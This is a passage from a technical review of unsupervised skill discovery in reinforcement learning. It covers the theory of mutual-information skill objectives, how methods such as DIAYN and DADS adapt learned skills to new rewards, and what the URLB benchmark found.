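Two natural fixes also fail. The first maximises the information that states and actions together give about the skill. This allows up to $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\mathcal{A}|$ skills, but the extra ones may take different actions without reaching new vertices of the state polytope. In an example with six vertices, Eysenbach and colleagues found three with this objective, the same number as before. The second fix trains one policy for each state-action pair, rewarding the agent only when that pair occurs. Eysenbach and colleagues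 give a three-state example in which none of these policies is optimal for a reward given equally in states one and two.

The limit of $|\mathcal{S}|$ skills matters little for a robot, whose joint angles and speeds take a practically unlimited number of values. The objective's bias towards policies far from the average is more worrying, because those may not be the policies needed for a later reward.

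### The best starting point against the worst reward

The positive result concerns the average occupancy instead of the separate skills. Eysenbach and colleagues model adaptation as a move from a starting occupancy $\rho$ to a new achievable occupancy $\rho^*$. Given a reward $r$, the agent chooses the move with the lowest total cost:

$$C(\rho, r) = \min_{\rho^*}\Big[\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{regret}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big].$$

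The regret is the reward the agent still misses after adapting, compared with the best achievable occupancy $\rho^+$. The divergence is a charge for moving away from the start. The theorem is

$$\min_{\rho}\max_{r}\, C(\rho, r) = \max_{p(z)} I(S;Z),$$

and the best start is $\bar\rho$, the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information. A short proof has three steps:

1. The agent can always move all the way to the best occupancy $\rho^+$. It then has no regret and pays $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^+\|\rho)$, so no reward can cost more than the divergence of the farthest achievable occupancy.
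2. Some reward does cost that much. Let $\rho^+$ be the farthest occupancy and set $r(s) = \ln\big(\rho^+(s)/\rho(s)\big)$. Wherever the agent stops, its total cost is at least $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^+\|\rho) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\|\rho^+)$, so stopping short saves nothing.
3. The best start is therefore the point whose divergence to the farthest achievable occupancy is smallest. A classical theorem of information theory identifies this point as $\bar\rho$ and the remaining divergence as the maximum mutual information.

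Eysenbach and colleagues' proof uses the formula $\rho^*(s) \propto \rho(s)e^{r(s)}$, which can give an occupancy that the environment does not allow. The argument above does not use the formula, so the theorem still holds. Eysenbach and colleagues compare the problem to choosing a site for a facility so that the farthest customer is as near as possible. This comparison explains how an objective that pushes skills apart can also produce a good starting point, since the objective pulls the average of the skills towards whichever policy is farthest away.

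In the three-action world, adapting from the average takes at most 0.463 nats. Adapting from the first skill could take 2.46 nats, because the second skill might be the best one for the reward.

If state three gives a reward of 1, the idealised agent raises its share of time there from 5% to about 12.5%, with a penalty of 0.043 nats and a remaining regret of 0.075. If the reward is 1.56 or more, the agent raises that share to the maximum of 20%, with a penalty of 0.140 nats. Because the objective adds rewards to nats, the size of the reward affects how far the agent adapts, even though it does not change which policy is best.

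The advantage over an untrained agent can be small. An agent that picks its actions at random in this world has an occupancy of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and a worst case of 0.479 nats, only 0.016 more than the optimum. If the reward is in state three, the random agent starts ahead because it spends twice as much time there. Random actions would probably be a much worse start in a large maze, where they rarely take an agent far. The theorem only ranks starting points, and the gap between the best one and an untrained policy depends on the environment.

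### What the idealised adaptation leaves out

The divergence term could be justified as a way to keep the agent from overreacting to a few noisy reward samples, or as representing the effort of learning. In support of the second reading, Eysenbach and colleagues show that the adaptation is equivalent to one step of natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes a probability distribution, in this case the state occupancy.

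A real agent cannot adjust its occupancy directly. It changes the weights of a network and has to act in the environment to find out how this changes which states it visits. The theorem leaves out collecting this data, estimating the occupancies from it and training the network. It also assumes that the agent knows the whole reward function, whereas an agent with a sparse reward may first have to find out where the reward is. The agent uses its fine-tuning steps for these tasks, so a cost in nats cannot be converted into a number of steps saved. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic and idealized".

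They also simplify pre-training by giving each skill its own parameters. In practice, one network holds all the skills and may be unable to produce some of the occupancies, which would leave holes in the polytope.

The theorem also lets the algorithm choose how often to run each skill, which DIAYN does not do. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) constructs a world where two skills reach about 0.223 nats if the agent runs one of them 40% of the time, but only 0.216 if it runs both equally often. The paper also proves that a uniform prior loses nothing when the codes form a continuous range, because a larger part of the range can then be assigned to a behaviour that should run more often. This proof supports DIAYN's fixed prior in principle, but does not cover the small set of separate codes that DIAYN uses.

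### Starting from one skill

An agent that started from the average occupancy would draw a skill at random for each episode, but most practical methods start from a single skill. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, therefore define a different worst-case cost, the largest distance from any task's optimal occupancy to that of the nearest learned skill.

This changes the conclusion about the three-action world, where the third action is 0.785 nats from the nearest skill by the same KL divergence, compared with 0.140 from the average. Leaving that action out looked harmless when the agent could start from the average, but an agent that has to start from one skill must change its policy much more to reach it.

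Yang and colleagues also drop the assumption that rules out coincidences. In their three-state example, five vertices lie equally far from the average. Three well-spread vertices can maximise the mutual information, but so can three vertices of which two are very close together. To favour the well-spread set, they propose a second measure, LSEPIN (least separability and informativeness), and relate higher values to lower adaptation cost.

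Yang and colleagues then replace KL divergence with Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between states. Unlike KL divergence, it is the same in both directions. They show that one objective based on it, WSEP, can discover more vertices than maximizing mutual information does, and that a related algorithm, PWSEP, can in theory find all of them.

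*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) takes another approach to vertex discovery. It shows that the problem is equivalent to finding a convex coverage set, a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every weighted sum of some given features. Its method, SFOLS, searches for such sets, but covering every state-based reward requires as many features as there are states. With either approach, a complete set may need $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ policies. In all but small worlds, an agent therefore has to leave some vertices out, and the choice of which to omit matters.

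### Average rewards instead of the worst one

*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) defines optimal pre-training as pre-training that maximises the average return over a prior, an assumed probability distribution of rewards. An agent prepared for the worst possible reward, by contrast, may be preparing for one it will never meet. With unlimited memory and computation, an agent could store the best policy for every reward, but a practical agent has to summarise the reward in a short code, so different rewards end up sharing a policy.

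Ollivier proves that, because the return is linear in the reward, the best policy for such a group is the optimal policy for the group's average reward. Suppose one code covers two equally likely tasks, reaching state one and reaching state three. In the three-action world, the first action earns 0.475 on average across the two tasks and the third earns 0.30, so the agent should always take the first.

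The skills do better on average than in the worst case. If the reward is equally likely to be in any of the three states, an agent that can choose between the first two actions earns 0.617 on average, and adding the third action raises this only to 0.667. But if the reward is in state three more than 62.5% of the time, and the agent can keep only two policies, it should replace one of the first two actions with the third. Mutual information cannot reflect this, because it does not depend on which rewards are likely.

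The difficulty is choosing the prior. Ollivier considers several that assume little about the task, including an independent random reward in every state and goals in randomly chosen states. With independent random rewards, the best objective is almost the same as that of VISR, an earlier method that combines skill diversity with successor features. VISR's diversity objective therefore comes close to maximising average return under this prior, although it was derived differently. Maximising average return does not guarantee a broad range of skills, since Ollivier finds that some priors lead to unexpectedly narrow features.

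Ji and colleagues also average over random rewards, but their agent can only pick the best skill it has already learned. Each state's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance equal, in the simplest case, to the number of states. If $J$ is the average reward per step that the best skill earns, they prove for finite worlds that

$$J \;\ge\; \frac{I(S;Z)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8.$$

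The guaranteed reward is thus about half the mutual information in nats. Unlike the worst-case theorem, this result does not assume idealised adaptation after the reward arrives, except that the agent can work out which skill is best.

The bound can be loose, and it does not rank sets of skills. For the two skills in the three-action world, it guarantees 0.23, while the exact value of $J$ is 0.83. Adding the third action as an equally likely skill lowers the mutual information from 0.463 to 0.334 but raises $J$ to 0.85, because the agent can ignore a skill it does not need.

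Ji and colleagues give a similar example with two starting states. From the first, the agent can reach either of two targets with certainty. From the second, it can aim at any of three targets but hits the intended one only 77% of the time. The first start has more mutual information (0.69 nats against 0.39), but the second has the higher $J$ (0.95 against 0.80). Part of that gap arises because the variance grows with the number of targets. With equal variance in every state, the first start would have a slightly higher $J$ (0.56 against 0.55). Even with equal variance, though, raising the hit rate to 80% puts the second start ahead again, so the start with less mutual information can still have the higher $J$.

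Comparing starting states raises the question of where an agent should wait for its reward. Ji and colleagues tested this on a small grid where a key opens extra areas. An agent that sought the state with the highest achievable mutual information first fetched the key, then went to the middle of the grid. Skill-discovery methods generally take the starting state as fixed, so they do not learn to prepare in this way.

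The bound also assumes that rewards vary in every direction. If they vary less in some directions, the guarantee shrinks, and if they do not vary at all in one, it disappears. Ji and colleagues construct skills with arbitrarily high mutual information that all earn the same return, because the reward depends only on something all the skills do equally. Their proof does not show that another policy would have earned more, but in the three-action world another policy would earn more when the reward is always in state three.

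When states are continuous, as a robot's positions are, high mutual information does not by itself guarantee that choosing among skills will noticeably change the return, even if the reward is smooth. Ji and colleagues consider skills that each lead to a different point within a tiny region. With 1,000 skills, a discount factor of 0.99 and a region one centimetre in radius, the mutual information is about 6.8 nats. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the skills' average rewards per step differ by no more than 0.02.

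## How are learned skills put to work on a given reward?

In practice, an agent has to adapt using only its trained networks and a limited number of rewarded steps. VIC continued to train its already trained policy with the new reward added. DIAYN either fine-tuned its best skill or trained a meta-controller to switch between skills. A later method, DADS, learned to predict what each skill does and then planned with those predictions.

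### Adding the reward to the practice

Gregor and colleagues used the version of VIC without codes for their test in the 15-by-15 grid. When they placed a reward in one cell, the agent continued training its policy on a combined reward:

$$r = r_I + 30\, r_E,$$

where $r_I$ is the intrinsic reward and $r_E$ the extrinsic one. The agent kept what it had learned about moving between rooms, but still had to find the reward and learn to return to it. In a grid of 225 cells, the intrinsic reward for an attempt averages at most $\ln 225 \approx 5.4$ nats. If reaching the rewarded cell pays 1, the weight of 30 makes that reward dominate once the agent has found it. Until then, the intrinsic reward keeps sending the agent to many different cells.

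The comparison agent was trained on the extrinsic reward alone with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. It had neither the practice nor the intrinsic reward, so its slower learning does not show how much the practice contributed. Gregor and colleagues also varied the length of practice, which is a cleaner comparison because they kept the intrinsic reward throughout.

### Keeping the best skill

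DIAYN's simplest procedure starts from a single skill:

1. The agent runs each skill on the task and records its return.
2. It keeps the skill with the highest return and fixes that skill's code.
3. The new learner starts with the pre-trained weights of the actor (the policy network) and the critic, a network that estimates the return still to come.
4. Both networks continue training on the extrinsic reward.

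The agent reuses the skill's way of moving, such as its balance and gait, but it must still learn from the reward how to improve that behaviour. The critic must also learn to predict a different return.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared an agent that started from a learned skill with one that had the same architecture but random initial weights. They tested both on three robots, Half Cheetah, Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Averaged over five random seeds, the agent that started from a skill learned faster on all three.

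The quality of the best skill varied by robot. Some Hopper skills hopped or stood for a whole episode and scored at least 1,000, while standard algorithms trained on the task reach 1,000 to 3,000. Some Half Cheetah skills already ran forwards. No Ant skill scored above 1,000, which is roughly what an untrained Ant gets for doing nothing, because the benchmark gives a bonus for survival. Most Ant skills walked in arcs, but the task was to run straight ahead. A skill that had already solved the task therefore can't explain the faster learning on Ant. More likely, the network had learned to coordinate the legs, which was still useful when the direction had to change.

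### What it costs to choose a skill

Finding the best skill takes environment steps in which the agent receives the external reward. Trying 50 skills for one 1,000-step episode each, for example, uses 50,000 such steps before fine-tuning begins. That is 5% of the one million steps covered by DIAYN's longest fine-tuning curves, but half of the 100,000 steps that URLB allows for fine-tuning. The total is lower if episodes end early, but skills that act randomly may need several trials each, and five trials per skill would raise it to 250,000 steps.

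Eysenbach and colleagues leave pre-training off their learning curves, but their reason does not apply to these trials, because someone or something has to supply the reward for them and each new task needs new trials.

Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, compared several ways to make the choice. They pre-trained a simulated robot arm for two million steps with CIC, a later skill-discovery method with continuous codes. They then measured the return of the chosen skill before any fine-tuning, averaged over three seeds:

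| How the agent chooses | Trials on the task | Reaching a target | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| Scores saved practice episodes with the new reward | None | 43.9 | 23.6 |
| Tries ten random skills | Ten episodes | 85.0 | 74.3 |
| Tries ten evenly spaced skills | Ten episodes | 97.3 | 72.1 |
| Matches the rewards | None | 95.9 | 80.2 |

Intrinsic Reward Matching, the method in the last row, uses the discriminator, which most methods throw away after pre-training. For each code, the discriminator defines an intrinsic reward that the corresponding skill has learned to maximise. The agent can therefore look for the code whose intrinsic reward most resembles the extrinsic reward.

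To compare two rewards, the method calculates both on a batch of sampled states and removes differences that would not affect the best policy. It then measures their correlation $\rho$ and converts it to the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is zero when the rewards are perfectly correlated and one when they are perfectly negatively correlated. The method searches over codes using only computation, so the robot does not have to move.

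Matching reduces the number of trials only if the agent can evaluate the reward function in any state. Adeniji and colleagues also needed rough limits on the robot's workspace to sample sensible states. Matching did not always find a better skill than trials did. On a light-switch task in a simulated kitchen, a repeated search by trial scored 208, while the same kind of search by matching scored 182.

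Scoring saved episodes, which seems to take equally little work, did worse than a random choice on the pushing task. This is possibly because the skills kept changing during pre-training, so an episode saved earlier under a given code may not match what that code does now.

### A critic trained on the wrong reward

During fine-tuning, the actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. A critic from DIAYN's pre-training rates actions by how recognisable they make the skill. Suppose a robot has 50 skills, one of which is running forwards, and the new task is to jump. Running keeps that skill recognisable and earns an intrinsic reward of up to 3.91 nats per step. If jumping looks like a different skill, its intrinsic reward is negative. The actor will therefore shift away from jumping until the critic has learned the new reward.

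A difference in scale between the pretraining reward and the task reward can also slow adaptation. With a discount factor of 0.99, a pretrained critic could predict a return of up to $3.91/0.01 = 391$ for a perfectly recognisable skill. If the new task gives a single reward of 1, that prediction is about 390 too high. The error shrinks slowly because each update moves an estimate towards the reward just received plus 0.99 times the critic's estimate for the next state, which may also be too high. In an idealised case where all the estimates are too high by the same amount, a full round of updates removes only 1% of the error, so halving it takes about 69 rounds.

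Eysenbach and colleagues nevertheless found that reusing the critic made learning faster still. They attribute this to the intrinsic reward being close to the task reward for the best skill. This is plausible for their benchmarks, where the two rewards are similar in size. With 50 skills, a fully recognisable skill receives an intrinsic reward of about 3,900 nats in a 1,000-step episode, and standard algorithms score 1,000 to 5,000 on Half Cheetah. Choosing the skill by its task return also helps, since a skill that runs forwards can receive both rewards for the same behaviour. But the rewards agree only in the states that the skill already visits, and there is no reason to expect them to agree on a task that rarely gives reward.

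*Behavior From the Void* (2021) introduces APT, which pre-trains an agent to make its observations as varied as possible instead of learning skills. The paper reports that fine-tuning with a pre-trained value function works best when the pre-training reward and the task reward have a similar scale. It suggests that a mismatch may explain APT's weaker results in games with frequent rewards.

In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) always discard the pretrained critic. They keep the actor for URLB's walking robots, which receive frequent rewards, but not for the robot arm, which has to find a reward in a specific place. An actor that has learned to move far from the start may keep missing that place.

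These choices raised the overall normalised score from 76.6% to 83.1% for Plan2Explore, an exploration method that learns a model of the environment. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of dropping the critic from that of dropping the arm's actor. Plan2Explore doesn't learn skills, so the result is only indirect evidence about DIAYN's critic.

### Choosing a new skill every few steps

A single skill may not be enough for a task with several stages. A meta-controller can combine skills as follows:

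1. The agent freezes its skills, so their weights no longer change.
2. The meta-controller observes the state and picks a code.
3. The chosen skill runs for $k$ steps, and the extrinsic reward from those steps becomes the reward for that choice.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the meta-controller, which then picks again.

The agent keeps the skills fixed and uses the reward only to learn which skill to run in each state. If each skill runs for $k = 100$ steps, a 1,000-step episode requires ten decisions instead of 1,000, which makes it much easier to tell which decision led to a reward. However, the agent cannot switch skills partway through the $k$ steps, and it cannot learn any movement that its skills lack.

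Eysenbach and colleagues began with a point agent in a square box. They spread 25 goals evenly over the box and penalised the agent for its squared distance from the goal. Agents with more skills earned more reward. However, the skills covered the box so well that the meta-controller needed to choose only one of them, so this experiment did not test whether it could combine skills in sequence.

In one robot task, Half Cheetah had to clear hurdles 25 centimetres high and three metres apart, choosing a skill every 10 steps. In another, Ant started at the centre of a square with four-metre sides and had to visit the four corners in a fixed order before returning to the first. It chose a skill every 100 steps and received a reward of 1 for coming within half a metre of each of the five waypoints.

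The corners are about 2.8 metres from the centre, so Ant had to travel at least 2.3 metres in the right direction before it received any reward. An untrained policy that jitters its joints will rarely do this, but a meta-controller that picks walking skills at random has a better chance.

DIAYN's meta-controller outperformed TRPO, SAC and VIME on both tasks. TRPO learns only from its current policy's experience, SAC is the soft actor-critic algorithm that DIAYN also uses to train its skills, and VIME adds a bonus for exploration. A DIAYN variant with a hint that the robot's position mattered did even better on the Ant task.

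None of the three baselines had a set of skills or made decisions that lasted $k$ steps, so the experiment shows that the full method worked, but not how much of the gain came from skill discovery. A meta-controller choosing among randomly generated policies would have been a useful control, since it would also keep each choice for $k$ steps.

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), who introduced DADS in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, got a much worse result from DIAYN's skills. They trained a meta-controller to walk Ant to a goal, and it failed with DIAYN's skills but succeeded with DADS's. Both sets of skills had the hint about position. Sharma and colleagues blame the failure on how much DIAYN's skills vary, since running the same one twice could take Ant to quite different places. A meta-controller then sees different returns for the same choice and has trouble learning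 which choices are good.

This result does not contradict the DIAYN paper, because the tasks were different. Sharma and colleagues used goals up to 15 metres away along each axis, and their meta-controller chose a new skill every 10 steps instead of every 100. But the result suggests that DIAYN's earlier success depended on the set-up. It also shows a gap in DIAYN's objective, which rewards a skill for being recognisable and for acting randomly, but not for having the same effect each time.

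When a task has known stages, each with its own reward function, the agent may not need a meta-controller. Adeniji and colleagues divided the episode into equal parts and chose a skill for each part by matching rewards. On four tasks with obstacles, the best version of reward matching did better than selection by trial on the two harder tasks and worse on the two easier ones.

### Planning with a model of each skill

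DADS trains skills whose effects are predictable and learns to predict them at the same time. Its objective is the mutual information between the skill and the next state $s'$, given the current state:

$$I(s'; z \mid s) = H(s' \mid s) - H(s' \mid s, z).$$

This is the second form of mutual information, applied to changes of state. In place of a discriminator, DADS has a skill-dynamics network $q(s' \mid s, z)$ that predicts the next state. It compares the running skill $z$ with $L$ other codes $z_1, \dots, z_L$ drawn at random, and the intrinsic reward is

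$$r = \ln \frac{q(s' \mid s, z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s' \mid s, z_i)}.$$

If the network assigns the observed change a likelihood under the active skill that is eight times its average under the others, the reward is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats. DIAYN taught Half Cheetah to do flips, but the DADS reward discourages them because the landing is hard to predict. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the network also has to estimate the ratio's denominator, so the reward no longer comes from a guaranteed lower bound on the mutual information.

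When a task arrives, the agent plans over skills:

1. It draws a set of candidate plans, each a short sequence of codes, from a normal distribution.
2. The skill-dynamics network simulates each plan one step at a time, and the reward function scores the simulated states.
3. The agent moves the centre of the distribution towards the plans that scored well. A plan with total reward $r_k$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{10 r_k}$, so a lead of 0.1 multiplies its weight by about 2.7.
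4. After several rounds, the agent runs the first code of the resulting plan in the real environment, then plans again from wherever it ends up.

For goals with a reward at every step, Sharma and colleagues simulated 50 candidate plans in each of 10 rounds, and each plan used one skill for 10 steps. One decision therefore takes 5,000 simulated steps and no extra real ones. With sparse rewards, the agent has to look further ahead, so they used 200 candidate plans, each with four skills of 25 steps.

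The agent reuses the skills and the model it learned during practice, and learns nothing from the new reward. However, it needs the reward as a function that it can apply to states its model predicts. If a person judges each attempt, as in one of the settings that motivated DIAYN, the agent would first have to learn to predict that person's judgements.

### How well planning worked

Sharma and colleagues tested the planner on Ant, with goals drawn from a square with 30-metre sides. Their measure was the average distance to the goal over a 200-step episode, divided by the starting distance.

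The main comparison method also planned with a learned model, but its model predicted the effect of each action instead of each skill. One version of the model was trained on random movements, one while pursuing random goals, and one while pursuing the goal used in the test. Planning over skills beat all three. Continuous skill codes also did better than a set of 20 separate skills.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a meta-controller on the same DADS skills. It performed about as well as the planner but needed 200,000 additional steps for each goal.

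A further test compared the planner with a single policy on goals between 5 and 30 metres away. The policy received the offset to the goal as an input and had trained on goals up to 10 metres away along each axis. With frequent rewards, the planner was competitive within that range and declined gradually beyond it, while the policy failed abruptly. When the agent received a reward only on arrival, the policy could not navigate at all, but the planner did about as well as with frequent rewards for goals up to roughly 20 metres away.

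Part of this advantage comes from the choice of inputs. Sharma and colleagues left Ant's absolute position out of the inputs to both the skills and the model, so walking looks the same 30 metres out as at the start. The competing policy received offsets larger than any in its training. The planner's skills were also learned with the hint about position, which suits a navigation task. The results are good evidence that planning over predictable skills works for walking to a place, but they do not show that it would work equally well when a skill's effect depends on where the agent is.

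A later version of the method, off-DADS, reuses old experience to reduce the amount of practice needed. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a real four-legged robot, D'Kitty, that collected about 300,000 samples in 20 hours of training over three days. It learned to stay upright within the first hour and spent the next few hours trying to move around without falling. Sharma (2020), in *DADS*, reports that the robot could then walk to goals by planning with its learned skills. The 20 hours include hardware maintenance, which the assumption of free practice leaves out.

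## What did the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark find?

The experiments on VIC, DIAYN and DADS used different tasks, learning algorithms and amounts of training, so their results are hard to rank. Laskin and colleagues built URLB to make a ranking possible, and ran eight methods on the same twelve tasks with the same learning algorithm. Skill discovery did worse than two other kinds of practice, and often worse than no practice. About a year later, agents that learned a model of their surroundings came close to solving the benchmark or passed its threshold, most of them without using skills.

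### The robots and the shared learner

URLB has three simulated robots. The quadruped has to stand, walk, run or jump. The walker, which can only move in a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run or flip. The Jaco arm, which has six joints and a three-fingered gripper, has to reach a position at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right.

Each task comes in two versions. In one, the agent receives the state as a list of numbers. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025), a later paper that uses the same tasks, reports 24 numbers for the walker, 55 for the arm and 78 for the quadruped. In the other version, the agent receives only camera images and must also learn to interpret them. Comparing the two versions helps separate the difficulty of finding useful behaviour from that of learning to interpret images.

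Every agent learns from states with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm that trains on stored experience, and from pixels with DrQ-v2, a version of DDPG for images. The methods differ only in their intrinsic reward. This matters because, as Laskin and colleagues point out, small implementation differences can change performance a lot even when two methods nominally use the same algorithm.

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark let agents practise for up to two million steps, then fine-tuned them for 100,000, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Testing eight methods on twelve tasks, with two kinds of input, four lengths of practice and ten seeds, took 7,680 experiments and a hundred GPUs.

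### Three ways to practise

URLB sorts its eight methods into three families. A knowledge-based method seeks out what it cannot yet predict. Disagreement, for example, trains five networks $g_1,\dots,g_5$ to predict the next state and rewards the agent where their predictions differ:

$$r \propto \mathrm{Var}\big(g_1(s,a),\dots,g_5(s,a)\big).$$

In familiar states the networks have learned to make the same predictions, so the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. An older method, ICM, rewards prediction error. An ICM agent can get stuck watching something random, such as television static, because the error never goes away. Disagreement avoids this problem because its five networks eventually converge on the same prediction, even if that prediction is often wrong. The third method, RND, trains a network to match the output of a fixed random network and treats a large error as a sign that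 the state is new.

A data-based method tries to make its experience as varied as possible. APT compares the current state with a random sample of past ones and rewards the agent for being far from the twelve nearest:

$$r \propto \sum_{j=1}^{12}\log\lVert h(s)-h(s_j)\rVert,$$

where $h$ is a learned summary of the state. ProtoRL, the other data-based method, measures distances to the centres of clusters of past experience instead.

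The competence-based family consists of skill discovery methods. DIAYN's reward is again $\log q(z \mid s)$ plus a constant. With sixteen codes, this reward cannot exceed $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ nats per step, whereas APT's reward keeps growing as the agent gets farther from its past experience. APS adds APT's reward to a term that makes states predictable from the code. SMM combines a discriminator with a bonus for states the current skill rarely visits.

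### The scores after two million steps

*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reran all eight methods from states alongside its own new one. The table shows returns averaged over each robot's four tasks, as a percentage of the reference agent's return. The first row shows an agent that had no practice and trained on the task from random weights for the same 100,000 steps.

| Method | Family | Walker | Quadruped | Arm | All twelve tasks |
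|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | None | 69 | 28 | 49 | 49 |
| ICM | Knowledge | 59 | 20 | 49 | 43 |
| Disagreement | Knowledge | 50 | 43 | 60 | 51 |
| RND | Knowledge | 69 | 67 | 53 | 63 |
| APT | Data | 73 | 78 | 45 | 65 |
| ProtoRL | Data | 68 | 59 | 67 | 65 |
| DIAYN | Competence | 45 | 71 | 15 | 44 |
| APS | Competence | 51 | 48 | 38 | 46 |
| SMM | Competence | 71 | 11 | 21 | 34 |

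No method comes near 100%. Laskin and colleagues found that the best methods in the original benchmark scored 40–70% and concluded that none had solved it. They also found that random initialisation was competitive with most of the methods when learning from states. In the rerun, random initialisation beats four of the eight methods on average, including all three skill-discovery methods.

The value of practice depends a lot on the robot, which the overall average hides. An untrained quadruped learns little in 100,000 steps, and DIAYN's practice raises its score from 28% to 71%, the second-best result for that robot. On the arm, DIAYN's practice lowers the score from 49% to 15%. SMM's practice helps slightly on the walker but causes large losses on the other two robots.

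In the original experiments, no skill-discovery method had the highest mean return on any task. The only exceptions in the rerun were DIAYN on quadruped jumping (660 against APT's 648) and SMM on walker running (426 against RND's 406). Both leads are smaller than the standard errors, so they are weak evidence against the original finding. Laskin and Yarats likewise name APT, ProtoRL and RND as the leading methods and say the skill-based family did worse than the other two families. Laskin and colleagues suspect that this was because the sets of skills were too small.

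Most methods lost 20–50% of their performance when the agent had to learn from pixels. The untrained agent lost even more, which makes practice look more valuable with pixels. An agent that has practised has at least had time to learn how to interpret the images. Rajeswar and colleagues put the untrained agent at 17.7% from pixels and Disagreement, the best of the eight methods by their count, at 39.0%.

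Methods that do well from states do not reliably do well from pixels, though. APT did very well from states, but from pixels its walker scored 155 for standing after two million steps of practice, below the untrained walker's 212. DIAYN's quadruped scored 426 for standing from pixels, better than the untrained agent's 309 but only half its score from states.

### Longer practice sometimes did harm

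Laskin and colleagues tested whether agents adapt faster after longer practice, for each of the eighteen combinations of family, robot and kind of input. In nine of them, longer practice brought no improvement or made the agent worse. They considered this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods they tested.

The clearest case is APS on the arm. After 100,000 steps of practice from states, it scored 156, 164, 153 and 186 on the four reaching tasks, an average of 81% of the reference agent's score, compared with 49% for an untrained agent. After two million steps, it scored 96, 93, 65 and 81, an average of 41%, which is worse than the untrained agent.

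This also changes how skill discovery compares with the other approaches. After 100,000 steps of practice, APS had the highest score of the eight methods on eight of the twelve tasks, including all four for the quadruped. Its average over the twelve was 74%, higher than any twelve-task average in the table above. Part of that lead may be luck, because it comes from searching through many methods and lengths of practice for a good result. But the gaps on the quadruped tasks are large. For walking, APS scored 664 and the next-best method scored 265. So skill-based methods trail the others after two million steps of practice, but this isn't true of every skill-based method at every length of practice.

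DIAYN's quadruped averaged only 28% after 100,000 steps of practice, no better than an untrained one, compared with 71% after two million in the rerun. DIAYN's arm got worse over the same period. So there is no single best time to stop, and an agent that has not yet seen a reward cannot tell which saved copy will suit the task.

*EUCLID* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2022) compared the policies an arm had learned after 100,000, 500,000 and two million steps of practice. Each covered a different part of the space. Only the policy saved at 500,000 steps helped with the later task, because it happened to concentrate on the area around the object. Yuan and colleagues conclude that behaviour learned later tends to suppress behaviour learned earlier. If so, longer practice can easily replace a useful behaviour with a useless one before the task arrives.

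### What the benchmark rewards

URLB's scores depend on several design choices, including the reference agent, which is an ordinary DDPG agent trained for two million steps. This agent is not the best possible one for the task. A score of 100% therefore means matching DDPG, and a better learning algorithm can reach it without any improvement in unsupervised pretraining.

Dividing by the reference agent's return also compresses some differences between methods. An agent with no practice already reaches 91% on the walker's standing task, so even perfect practice could add only nine points. The same comparison on quadruped running starts at 18% and leaves room for 82 points. An average over all twelve tasks weights these two equally, although the standing task leaves a good method little room to show an improvement.

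The budget of 100,000 steps favours practice that leaves the agent close to the right behaviour. The walking robots get only a hundred attempts, because each of their episodes lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that starts out worse but would overtake the others after 300,000 steps still ranks below them.

Skill-based agents also have to choose a skill. According to the CIC paper, the agent spends the first 4,000 of its 100,000 steps trying different codes, then keeps the one that seems best and trains on the task for the rest. If DIAYN divided the 4,000 steps equally among its sixteen codes, each would get 250 steps, a quarter of an episode. After so short a trial, the agent may easily pick the wrong code. Laskin and colleagues expected better fine-tuning methods to help, especially for agents with skills.

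The tasks are narrow, too. The four arm tasks differ only in where the arm must reach, and most of the others involve balancing or moving around. None requires the agent to run several skills in order, so URLB does not test the main use of a meta-controller. Laskin and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are far simpler than real robotics. They also left out agents that take a goal as input, and they did not measure how varied the agents' experience was during practice.

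A subtler problem is that the experimenters used task rewards to decide how the agent should practise, even though the agent never saw these rewards during practice. Laskin and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each method and kept the ones that performed best. According to the CIC paper, they ran this search on the tasks themselves. Someone with a new robot and a single new task could not do the same without repeating the whole practice phase for every setting.

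All eight methods had this help, so it probably distorts their ranking less than their absolute scores. The untrained agent had no practice settings to tune, and its learning settings came from earlier work. The comparison between practice and no practice therefore favours practice, which makes it more striking that the untrained agent did so well.

The methods ranked differently when the benchmark was rerun for the CIC paper, even though both runs used the same code and ten seeds. In the URLB paper's table, Disagreement averages 75% on the quadruped after two million steps from states, and APT averages 52%. In the rerun, Disagreement scores 43% and APT 78%. The standard errors are far too small to explain this reversal, and its cause is unclear. DIAYN's failure on the arm appears in both sets of results, so it is safer to rely on than the exact order of the leading methods.

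### Practising with a world model

Rajeswar and colleagues argue that URLB's agents carried over the wrong things from practice. The actor, the critic and the network that processes the images had all learned from an intrinsic reward, which disappears when the agent is given a task, even though the physics stays the same. The researchers therefore had the agent learn a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a short summary and predicts how the summary will change after an action. Once given the task, the agent also learns to predict the reward, and can then practise inside the model without moving the robot.

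Their results from pixels show how the model and the practice work together:

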